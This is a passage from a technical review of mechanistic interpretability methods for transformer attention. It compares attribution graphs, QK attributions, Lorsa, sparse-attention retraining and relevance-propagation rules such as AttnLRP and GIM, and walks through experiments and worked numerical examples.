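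These figures depend on the selection rule. With plain ReLU features, which grow smoothly from zero, the error was only 0.075 without reselection and 0.022 with it. The JumpReLU features in attribution graphs also jump when they cross their threshold, so they may have some of the same problem, but Li reports no measurements for them.

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted features back into the model on sentences where it had to choose the right verb form. The average error in predicting the logit difference was 0.285 with reselection and 0.146 without it, compared with 0.237 for a guess that nothing would change. Li attributes the larger error with reselection to the part of the vector that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. In the model, this remainder changes along with the features and offsets much of their jump,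 but the experiment held it at its old value. Local replacement models also hold their error terms constant, so errors that partly cancel in an ordinary graph could become visible once one of them is corrected.

### How researchers now check their graphs

Several studies justify their transcoders by comparing the replacement model's outputs with the original's. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) uses attribution graphs to study why small wording changes alter a model's answers, and reports that accuracy with the transcoders stayed within 4.7 points of the original's. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs of an image model, and the top answer stayed the same in 90.2% of cases. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 targeted MLPs in an image generator, without error terms. The new pictures kept their composition but lost fine detail.

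These tests of fit are stricter than those a local replacement model passes, because no error terms correct for mismatches. They still cannot distinguish a faithful transcoder from the lookup table in the Boolean example, which matched its network perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that agreement of outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. The paper compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, whose relevance to the organism of interest needs its own justification. Perturbing the original model provides some of that justification, which the paper recognizes by noting that the effects are measured in the original's output.

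Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, rely on such interventions to study whether language models plan a word before writing it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" may already have planned "accountant". They used per-layer transcoders to build graphs for five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They describe the edges as exact only when the model's attention patterns and normalization scales are held fixed.

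In the graph for the largest model, features for accounting activate features that promote "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set planning features like these to zero in prompts where a model chose the right article, and multiplied them by five in prompts where it chose the wrong one. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a", the more common article, which models may choose without any plan. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

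In the graph, the planning features also work partly through later features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that only direct effects could reach the output. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. This supports the indirect effects in the graph.

Hanna and Ameisen also applied the method to rhyming couplets. Features that signal the approaching end of the second line make Qwen-3's attention heads attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme features from there. The graph's edges can show the copying but not why the heads attended there, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish the reason with separate experiments.

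## Prompts where the attention pattern decides the answer

On many prompts, as with the rhyming couplets, the hard part is choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases freezing the attention patterns "renders our attribution graphs essentially useless". For their published case studies, they picked prompts "where this is not too much of an issue", because attention patterns are not central to the computation. That is a sensible way to introduce a method, but it makes the case studies a poor guide to how well a graph will work on an arbitrary prompt. They suspect that attention is central on a wide variety of prompts.

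### What the frozen graphs show

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote the word "Sally", and to its logit. But the graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting" or "loved". The usual explanation is induction, where the model copies "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" the first time and the current token is "Aunt" again. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this step in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might count as a regression here.

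A multiple-choice question gives a similar result. Haiku answers "B" when asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is the only interesting step. If the question had been about the American Civil War, we would expect the graph to trace the answer "C" to the token "C" in the same way.

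Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that are active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that the last position attends to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature and copies the option's letter from there. They also mention that the model might tag the letter "B" and its answer "1945" with a common label, then use that label to attend directly to "B". The graph does not show which of these mechanisms the model uses.

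The graph's failure is less clear on the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", where the answer is "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote their first letters, while "National" has minimal influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that "National" acts mainly by influencing attention patterns. But the prompt already contains the N, so the answer needs no letter from "National", and the word's low score may be correct. The hypothesis could be tested by replacing "National". It would hold if the replacement lowered the logit of "DAG" in the ordinary model, but not when the attention patterns stayed at their recorded values.

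### Expanding an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, members of the same team published a way to fill the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand both sides of the attention score. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, so that the vector at each position is a sum of feature components, a bias and an error. Putting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

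$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m}\sum_{m'}\big(W_Q\,\hat{x}_i[m]\big)^{\top}\big(W_K\,\hat{x}_j[m']\big).$$

Each term pairs a component $m$ at the position the head attends from with a component $m'$ at the position it attends to. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They sort the terms by size and display each one with descriptions of its two features.

The terms sum exactly to the score, and here no arbitrary rule is involved, because multiplication determines every term once the components are fixed. If we remove a feature from the query side and keep the normalization scale frozen, the score changes by exactly the total of that feature's terms. The expansion does not determine how to divide a term between its two features, but a researcher who wants to know which features matched each other doesn't need to divide it.

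The number of terms is a practical problem. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. The analyst therefore has to choose which scores are worth expanding.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Kamath and colleagues make that choice with head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph. Head loadings are hard to compute in a transcoder graph, because an edge can span many layers and pass through a different head in each. Suppose a model has 12 heads per layer and two features are five layers apart. A path can go through one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer, so there are $13^5$, or about 370,000, combinations. Paths can also pass through different token positions, which increases the number further.

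The remedy is to place features at every layer as checkpoints, so that no edge crosses more than one head. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Two of them, multi-token transcoders (which imitate an attention layer) and sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, let errors accumulate in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on sparse autoencoders for the residual stream itself, with edges only between adjacent layers. An edge from a source feature $s$ at position $j$ to a target feature $t$ at position $i$ then has a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that goes through the residual connection. The attention part is

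$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\;a^{h}_{ij}\;v_t^{\top}W^{h}_{OV}\,v_s ,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors, and $a^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight. Each term of the sum is one head's loading. The attention weight still enters as a recorded constant, so a loading measures copying, as before. The QK attributions then help to explain the constant.

This method explains attention but gives up part of the account of MLPs. Unlike edges between transcoder features, edges between residual-stream features pass through the MLPs' nonlinearities, and Kamath and colleagues use gradients to compute attributions through them. These attributions are therefore no longer linear, and they may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

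### What the expanded scores revealed

#### Aunt Sally

In the induction example, a small set of heads carries the edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Their attention scores depend both on whether a token is a name and on whether it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only where those heads compute their attention scores, leaving the values available for copying unchanged. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns predicts no change, because the intervention affects the output only through the attention scores.

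They had to steer that many heads because the others seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. They attribute this to self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops, unless the later head's pattern is frozen.

The information that "Sally" is an aunt's name must also reach the "Sally" token, and a different group of heads carries it there. These heads have "first name" features on the query side and features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. They attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and mark the "Sally" position as coming after "Aunt". This is the two-step mechanism familiar from small models, though Haiku matches on more than the literal token.

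Several matches often contribute at once. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" on the query side matches a feature for "token after 'Mary'", and the aunt-or-uncle features on both sides match each other independently. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this description "a dramatic oversimplification".

#### Multiple choice and antonyms

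For the question about World War II, the heads that carry the edges to "B" generally tend to attend to correct answers because of the query-side bias, and this tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also injected them into option A or option C. They take the resulting changes in Haiku's answer as validating the mechanism.

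This explains more than tracing "B" to "B", but it leaves open what marked 1945 as correct. The graph points to features for 1945 as the end of World War II, and to features for the end of the war that are active on the words of the question. Beyond that, error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the graph does not explain how the model retrieves the fact.

Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (The opposite of "small" is ") with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but it didn't show why a head would turn one into the other on this prompt. A limited group of heads carried those edges. Inhibiting the "opposite" features on their query side made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key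 side had a similar but smaller effect. The request for an opposite therefore influences the answer at least partly by affecting where these heads attend.

#### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

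In both versions, features on the "banana" token were a strong input to the answer, and the differences between them did not explain why one prompt led to "Yes" and the other to "No". The prompts differed in which heads carried the information: "concordance heads" for yellow and "discordance heads" for red. In the QK attributions, the pair of yellow and banana raised the attention score of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana did the reverse. The concordance heads' output then activated features for plausible properties, while the discordance heads' output activated features for discordant statements. A graph that sums over heads and freezes their attention patterns traces both answers back to "banana" without showing which heads carried the information.

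These interventions are unusually convincing because Kamath and colleagues checked the attention patterns as well as the answer. On the yellow prompt, they added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads, possibly because a statement must pass several checks to be accepted as correct but can be rejected for failing one.

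The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" or the "6", and again there was no clear sign that Haiku first computed the sum. Since these graphs also have error nodes, Haiku could have computed the sum without the graphs showing it.

### What the expanded scores leave out

QK attributions explain attention scores, but a head's output depends on the attention pattern, and softmax makes each position's share of attention depend on the scores of the others. Imagine the Aunt Sally prompt also mentioned a man called Bob. Suppose a general match on names adds 4 to the scores of both "Sally" and "Bob", a match on aunts' names adds another 2 for "Sally", and "visiting" scores 0. The table shows how attention divides among the three words, and how that changes when either match is missing.

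| | Sally | Bob | visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Without the match on names | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Without the match on aunts' names | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Sorting the terms for "Sally" by size puts the match on names first, but the match on aunts' names matters much more for the choice of "Sally", because the match on names contributes equally to "Bob". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method provides the terms for every position, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

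A head may attend to a position mainly because it suppresses the others. In *HeadVis*, a follow-up that introduces a tool for inspecting heads across large amounts of text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Haiku that attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. So the foreign city seems to get the most attention because the head suppresses the other four, which the terms at the foreign city alone would not reveal. Luger and colleagues note that they have only studied individual pairs of tokens, so they would have missed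 any logic that depends on competition among keys.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that accounts directly for the competition between attention scores in softmax. To explain a head's attention weight, ACC++ splits the output of each earlier head or MLP into candidate signals along the main directions of that head's QK matrix. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the weight after softmax, so a signal that raises all the scores equally gets no credit. Then it removes the highest-scoring signals one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version used a linear substitute for softmax and included many spurious components. On IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B, replacing that substitute and defining signals more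 finely cut the average circuit from 7,086 edges to 215.

The threshold applies to one head's attention weight at a time, so passing it doesn't show that a signal mattered for the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately on IOI and found that removing signals often measurably affected performance. They also had a language model describe what each signal responds to. The descriptions beat chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

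Kamath and colleagues' features also miss some of the effect of token order. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. Attention scores in these models therefore depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream, where the features come from. For example, if a text mentions several aunts, one would expect the model to attend to the most recent, but Kamath and colleagues leave that question open. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors before analysing the attention score, so its explanation includes the effect of position.

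The autoencoder's errors also enter the scores as terms without an interpretation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders and measures how much of a score its features fail to explain. A researcher chooses a property, collects query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that don't, and uses the difference between the two sets to find the directions that encode the property. In a small trained head that had to find an item by two properties, swapping two keys' components along both sets of directions moved all the attention from one key to the other. The method stopped recovering the properties correctly when the head had too few dimensions to keep them separate. It also finds only properties that the researcher chose in advance.

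An explanation from one prompt also may not describe what a head generally does. When Luger and colleagues examined the head behind the multiple-choice answer on a broad sample of text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped classify sentiment and track who speaks next in a dialogue. The description "attends to correct answers" therefore predicts its behaviour on quizzes but very little of its behaviour elsewhere. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, finding content that the model has already marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced.

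### Replacing the attention layers

Since transcoders made MLPs easier to trace, researchers have tried to build an equivalent for attention, a layer of many simple heads that imitates the original layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that their first attempt produced some interpretable heads but had training difficulties they could not resolve. Their multi-token transcoders were more successful, but these combine the patterns of the model's own heads, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise. Another attempt matched query features with key features one to one. In nearly every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and the resulting patterns remained too inaccurate.

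An alternative called Lorsa has made more progress. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of Lorsa heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits. Many of its parameters ended up dead, contributing nothing, but *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that initializing each group of Lorsa heads with the weights and active directions of an original head sharply reduces the number of dead parameters.

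By April 2026 a public tool included these layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with Lorsa, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

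A list like this explains why a Lorsa head attended to a particular position. The model's own heads may have attended there for a different reason, just as a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by another mechanism, so these graphs need their own perturbation tests. Luger and colleagues also object that, because each unit writes along only one direction, a behaviour such as copying any token gets split across many units, although it may be better understood as one. The replacement heads' QK circuits are also still high-dimensional, which makes them hard to interpret.

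Researchers also disagree about whether single heads are the right thing to explain. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. If models do spread behaviours this way, expanding one head's score at a time could be misleading.

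### Making attention sparse

Instead of building better tools for an ordinary model, one can change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate $G_{ij}$ to every connection between two positions. The gate is open (1) or closed (0), and the probability that it is open depends on the same query and key as the attention score:

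$$G_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i^{\top}k_j)\big),\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\sum_j G_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\hat{x}_j .$$

They then continue training a finished model to minimize the expected number of open gates, while requiring its prediction loss to stay below a target. The training procedure automatically pushes harder for closed gates whenever the loss is under the target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose original loss was 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% of connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, an average head has fewer than ten open connections.

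The retrained models are much easier to trace. On a task that requires copying a string of letters, accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

Sparsity also reduces the problem of too many paths through the heads, without requiring checkpoints at every layer. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured each attention component's share of an edge by freezing that component and recomputing the edge. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the other version. Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero, they could skip most of the calculations,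 which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

These explanations apply to the retrained model, as with the models retrained without LayerNorm. The original may have worked differently, even though the loss barely changed. A copying circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9, which suggests that retraining either changed the mechanism or removed many backup heads. Even in the sparse model, Draye and colleagues freeze the attention patterns when they compute edges, then trace what influenced the queries and keys in a separate step.

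For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in Draye and colleagues' sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of those five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries mostly on features for words in quotation marks or brackets. This only partly matches the antonym circuit in Haiku, although Draye and colleagues describe the two as agreeing. In Haiku, removing the "opposite" features on the query side did the most damage.

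## Methods that send credit through the attention scores

QK attributions explain why a head attended where it did, but they keep that explanation separate from the credit for what the head copied. Several other methods combine the two into one score per token. When credit reaches a head, these methods divide it between the values and the attention scores, then pass both parts back to the tokens from which the values and scores were computed. A head's output is a product of attention weights and values, and nothing in the model determines how to divide credit between the two factors. For the same head, the rules below give the attention scores between none and two thirds of the credit.

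### Relevance propagation with constant attention weights

Most of these methods derive from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), where credit is called "relevance". At a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. Attention is not linear, and *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains what goes wrong if one ignores this and multiplies each input by its gradient.

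The head from earlier has attention scores of ln 3 and 0, values of 4 and 0, and an output of 3. The first value's gradient is its attention weight, so the value gets 4 × 0.75 = 3. The output rises by 0.75 per unit of the first score, so the score gets ln 3 × 0.75 = 0.82. But the score is the product of a query and a key, and this method gives each of them the full 0.82. The value, query and key therefore get a total of 4.65, although the output is only 3. Ali and colleagues proved that, for centred inputs, the excess at a head is twice the covariance between its scores and its values, which here is 2 × 0.82. At LayerNorm, by contrast, nearly all the relevance disappears, because lengthening a whole vector doesn't change its normalized version.

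Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator as constants. Each value then receives relevance in proportion to its weighted contribution,

$$R(v_j)=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_{j'}a_{ij'}\,v_{j'}}\,R(o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. In the example the value gets 3 and the score gets nothing. In practice, Ali and colleagues detach the same quantities in the code that Golden later detached, so for attention and normalization their method is a frozen decomposition run backwards.

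Ali and colleagues chose these constants so that relevance would add up from layer to layer. Many other splits would also do this, so the choice needs experimental support. They report that the method beat existing ones on most of their tests of adding and removing input features. But it covers only part of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations had no relevance rule for the MLP's nonlinearity, and Ali and colleagues used the ordinary gradient there. When a later method beats theirs, the reason may be how it handles the MLPs rather than the attention scores.

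### AttnLRP's rules

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, call the earlier approach CP-LRP and object that it cannot attribute anything to queries and keys. Their own method handles a head in several steps. Each product of an attention weight and a value first gives half of its relevance to either factor:

$$R(a_{ij})=\tfrac12\,\frac{a_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_{j'}a_{ij'}\,v_{j'}}\,R(o_i),$$

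and the same amount goes to $v_j$. (If the value has several entries, the rule adds up the weight's relevance over them.) The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax by its first-order Taylor expansion at the recorded scores, which gives

$$R(s_{ij})=s_{ij}\Big(R(a_{ij})-a_{ij}\sum_{j'}R(a_{ij'})\Big).$$

Finally, the score's relevance divides equally between the query and the key.

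On the example head, the value and the first weight each receive 1.5. The softmax rule converts the weight's 1.5 into ln 3 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 for the first score, and the second score gets zero because it is zero. The value and the scores therefore receive 1.91 of the output of 3. The remaining 1.09 goes to what Achtibat and colleagues call a hidden bias term. They argue that the softmax has this term because it outputs equal weights, not zeros, when all scores are zero. They count this relevance as preserved, but none of it reaches a token, so the method lacks completeness.

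Earlier LRP variants avoided the loss by sharing the bias term among the scores. In the example, that would give relevance to the second score, which is exactly zero, and the next step would divide by that zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, such variants produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$. AttnLRP gives up the exact sum to avoid this problem, and its relevances were at most 4 in magnitude.

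Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split between weight and value as the Shapley value of a product when the baseline for both factors is zero. This derivation depends on a baseline that softmax never reaches, because a head's attention weights can't all be zero. In the example, removing the component that supplies the ln 3 lowers the first weight only to 0.5, which is why the Shapley values were 2.5 and 0.5 instead of an equal split.

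This choice loses credit even when the scores are unimportant. If a head attends equally to every position because all its scores are zero, the values still lose half their credit, and nothing else receives it. The loss compounds, so content that reaches the output through two heads in succession keeps only a quarter of its credit.

The order of multiplication also affects how credit is divided. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies the first two numbers first, halving the credit at each multiplication gives them 6 each and the last number 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the first number gets 12 and the others get 6 each. They also trained a small image classifier whose attention has no softmax, so that either order computes the same function. The AttnLRP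 scores from the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. In ordinary attention the softmax fixes the order, but AttnLRP still gives values more credit than queries and keys because the formula nests queries and keys more deeply.

In the important case where a component of the query shifts both scores equally, the softmax rule correctly gives that component zero total credit. In the example, a component that adds 1 to both scores leaves the pattern unchanged, and it gains 0.19 through the first score and loses 0.19 through the second. But the credit doesn't cancel for the keys, because the first position's key gains 0.19 and the second's loses 0.19 even though the shift has no effect. The rules also don't account for what position itself contributes to a score. *Revisiting LRP* makes this criticism of existing LRP methods for transformers and attributes some of the missing relevance to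 the omission.

### AttnLRP against constant attention

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP mainly by removing tokens. They perturbed the most relevant tokens first, then repeated the test starting with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For question answering, they instead checked whether the top-ranked token was inside the marked answer.

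| Model and text | Measure | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Area between curves | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area between curves | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Top token in the answer | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD | Top token in the answer | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The largest gap, on Mixtral, is the least informative about attention, because Achtibat and colleagues link AttnLRP's advantage there to the model's extra nonlinear parts, namely its expert routing and gated MLPs. The gap is three points on Flan-T5, which they describe as having only standard attention layers. The SQuAD figures also measure plausibility, as they note, since a model may rely on words outside the marked answer.

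*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, testing AttnLRP on GPT-2 Small against a variant that blocks the gradient through the attention pattern. On 300 sentences from the Pile, the area between the curves was 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for the variant. Sending credit through the attention scores seemed to improve the ranking in this test.

On BERT, the result depends on the test. You et al. removed one token at a time from film reviews in two datasets, SST and IMDB, and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. In the table, higher is better in both columns, and the second column is again an area between removal curves.

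| Dataset and method | Correlation with single removals | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |

On SST, ignoring the scores matched the effects of removing single tokens much better but separated important from unimportant tokens slightly worse. On IMDB, it was no worse on either measure. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. When they held attention constant in only some layers, the match with single-token removals improved most for the middle and later layers.

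The task alone doesn't seem to explain why the models disagree. When Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP's area was 45% larger than CP-LRP's on film reviews and 39% larger on Wikipedia. One would expect credit for the scores to help more on Wikipedia, because predicting the next word of ordinary text often requires finding the right earlier word, while a sentiment classifier can get far by copying the content of words like "dull" and "great".

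### When attention is nearly certain

AttnLRP's softmax rule contains a gradient that nearly vanishes when a head attends almost entirely to one position. In the earlier variant of the example, with a score of ln 99 and a first weight of 0.99, the value receives 1.98 and the score receives 4.60 × 1.98 × 0.01 = 0.09, down from 0.41. The component behind the score receives less credit even though removing it now lowers the output by 1.96 instead of 1.

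Recomputing the softmax at the changed score corrects for this effect, called saturation. Without the component, the weight would fall by 0.49 to 0.5, and 0.49 × 4 gives the correct 1.96. AtP*, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching by Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda, does this for queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights and uses the gradient only for the part of the network after them. The correction is derived, in the sense that a head's output is linear in its weights when the values stay fixed. However, it estimates the effect of a replacement, and such effects need not sum to the output.

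Integrated gradients also avoid this problem because they add up slopes along a path instead of using only the final one. As the score grows from zero to ln 99, the attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and integrated gradients credit the score with the whole rise. Multiplying the final slope by the score gives only 0.05. ACC++, which finds the signals behind a head's attention without a replacement model, uses integrated gradients to assign credit to the attention scores. It doesn't calculate how much credit the attention weight should get for the head's output, so it doesn't have to divide credit between scores and values, but it also doesn't produce a single attribution score per token.

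### Scores that cover for one another

Lowering an attention score and recomputing the softmax can still fail to show that the score matters. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) consider a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value vector. Lowering either position's score shifts attention to the other, so the output stays the same. They call this attention self-repair.

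For example, suppose three positions have values of 1, 1 and 0, and scores of ln 50, ln 50 and 0. The output is 0.990. Setting one of the high scores to zero lowers it to 0.981, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0.667. The drop from zeroing both is 17 times the sum of the drops from zeroing each alone. The gradient with respect to the scores is also close to zero, which Edin and colleagues prove for any head whose strongly attended positions contribute equally. This also follows from the covariance formula, because the value at each of those positions is almost equal to the head's output.

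To see how common this is, they took attention patterns with several contributing positions and ablated the two largest scores, separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, ablating both scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects from gradients within the head instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components couldn't compensate for the ablation.

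GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. In that pass, it recomputes the softmax with the scores divided by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example, the third position's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.07, and the gradient on the two high scores cancels less completely. The same change also reduces saturation. GIM also freezes normalization scales and applies AttnLRP's halving wherever the model multiplies two quantities.

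Edin and colleagues defend the larger credit by comparing the two scores to soldiers in a firing squad, who are both responsible even though either shot alone would have been fatal. This is a good reason to give redundant scores some credit, but it doesn't explain why the temperature should be 2. They chose that value based on results from one model and two datasets, which also appear in the evaluation.

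They tested token rankings by comprehensiveness, expressed as a share of the original output. The table shows the FEVER results, where higher is better. (Edin and colleagues call CP-LRP "TransformerLRP".)

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
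| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

CP-LRP is clearly the weakest method in the table, but the gap may not be due to attention alone. These models have gated MLPs, where each neuron's output is a product of two factors. Without a rule for that product, multiplying by the gradient counts the output roughly twice, once for each factor. AttnLRP and GIM both correct this, so the table doesn't show how much of their lead comes from how they handle attention.

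Edin and colleagues tested the temperature separately from the rest of GIM. Without it, freezing normalization and halving at products already improved the rankings substantially for every model. Adding the temperature improved them further for most models, especially the Llama models and Gemma-2 2B, but sometimes made them worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and the researchers could not establish why. They caution that the temperature alters gradients in several ways, so the improvement may not come from countering self-repair.

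For internal components, GIM was compared with attribution patching, integrated gradients and the softmax correction from AtP*. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did much better in the early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and later ones.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

DePass carries each component forward through the network, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead carries one vector per position backward. It starts with $u_y$, the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit. At each lower layer, it computes an "effective target", a vector whose dot product with a component's output there gives that component's share of the logit. One backward pass is therefore enough to compute the shares of all tokens, heads and neurons. On SQuAD prompts,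 LTP took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass.

At a head, LTP sends the target back along three paths and combines them with weights that add up to 1:

$$g_{\text{head}}=\mu_Q\,g_Q+\mu_K\,g_K+\mu_V\,g_V .$$

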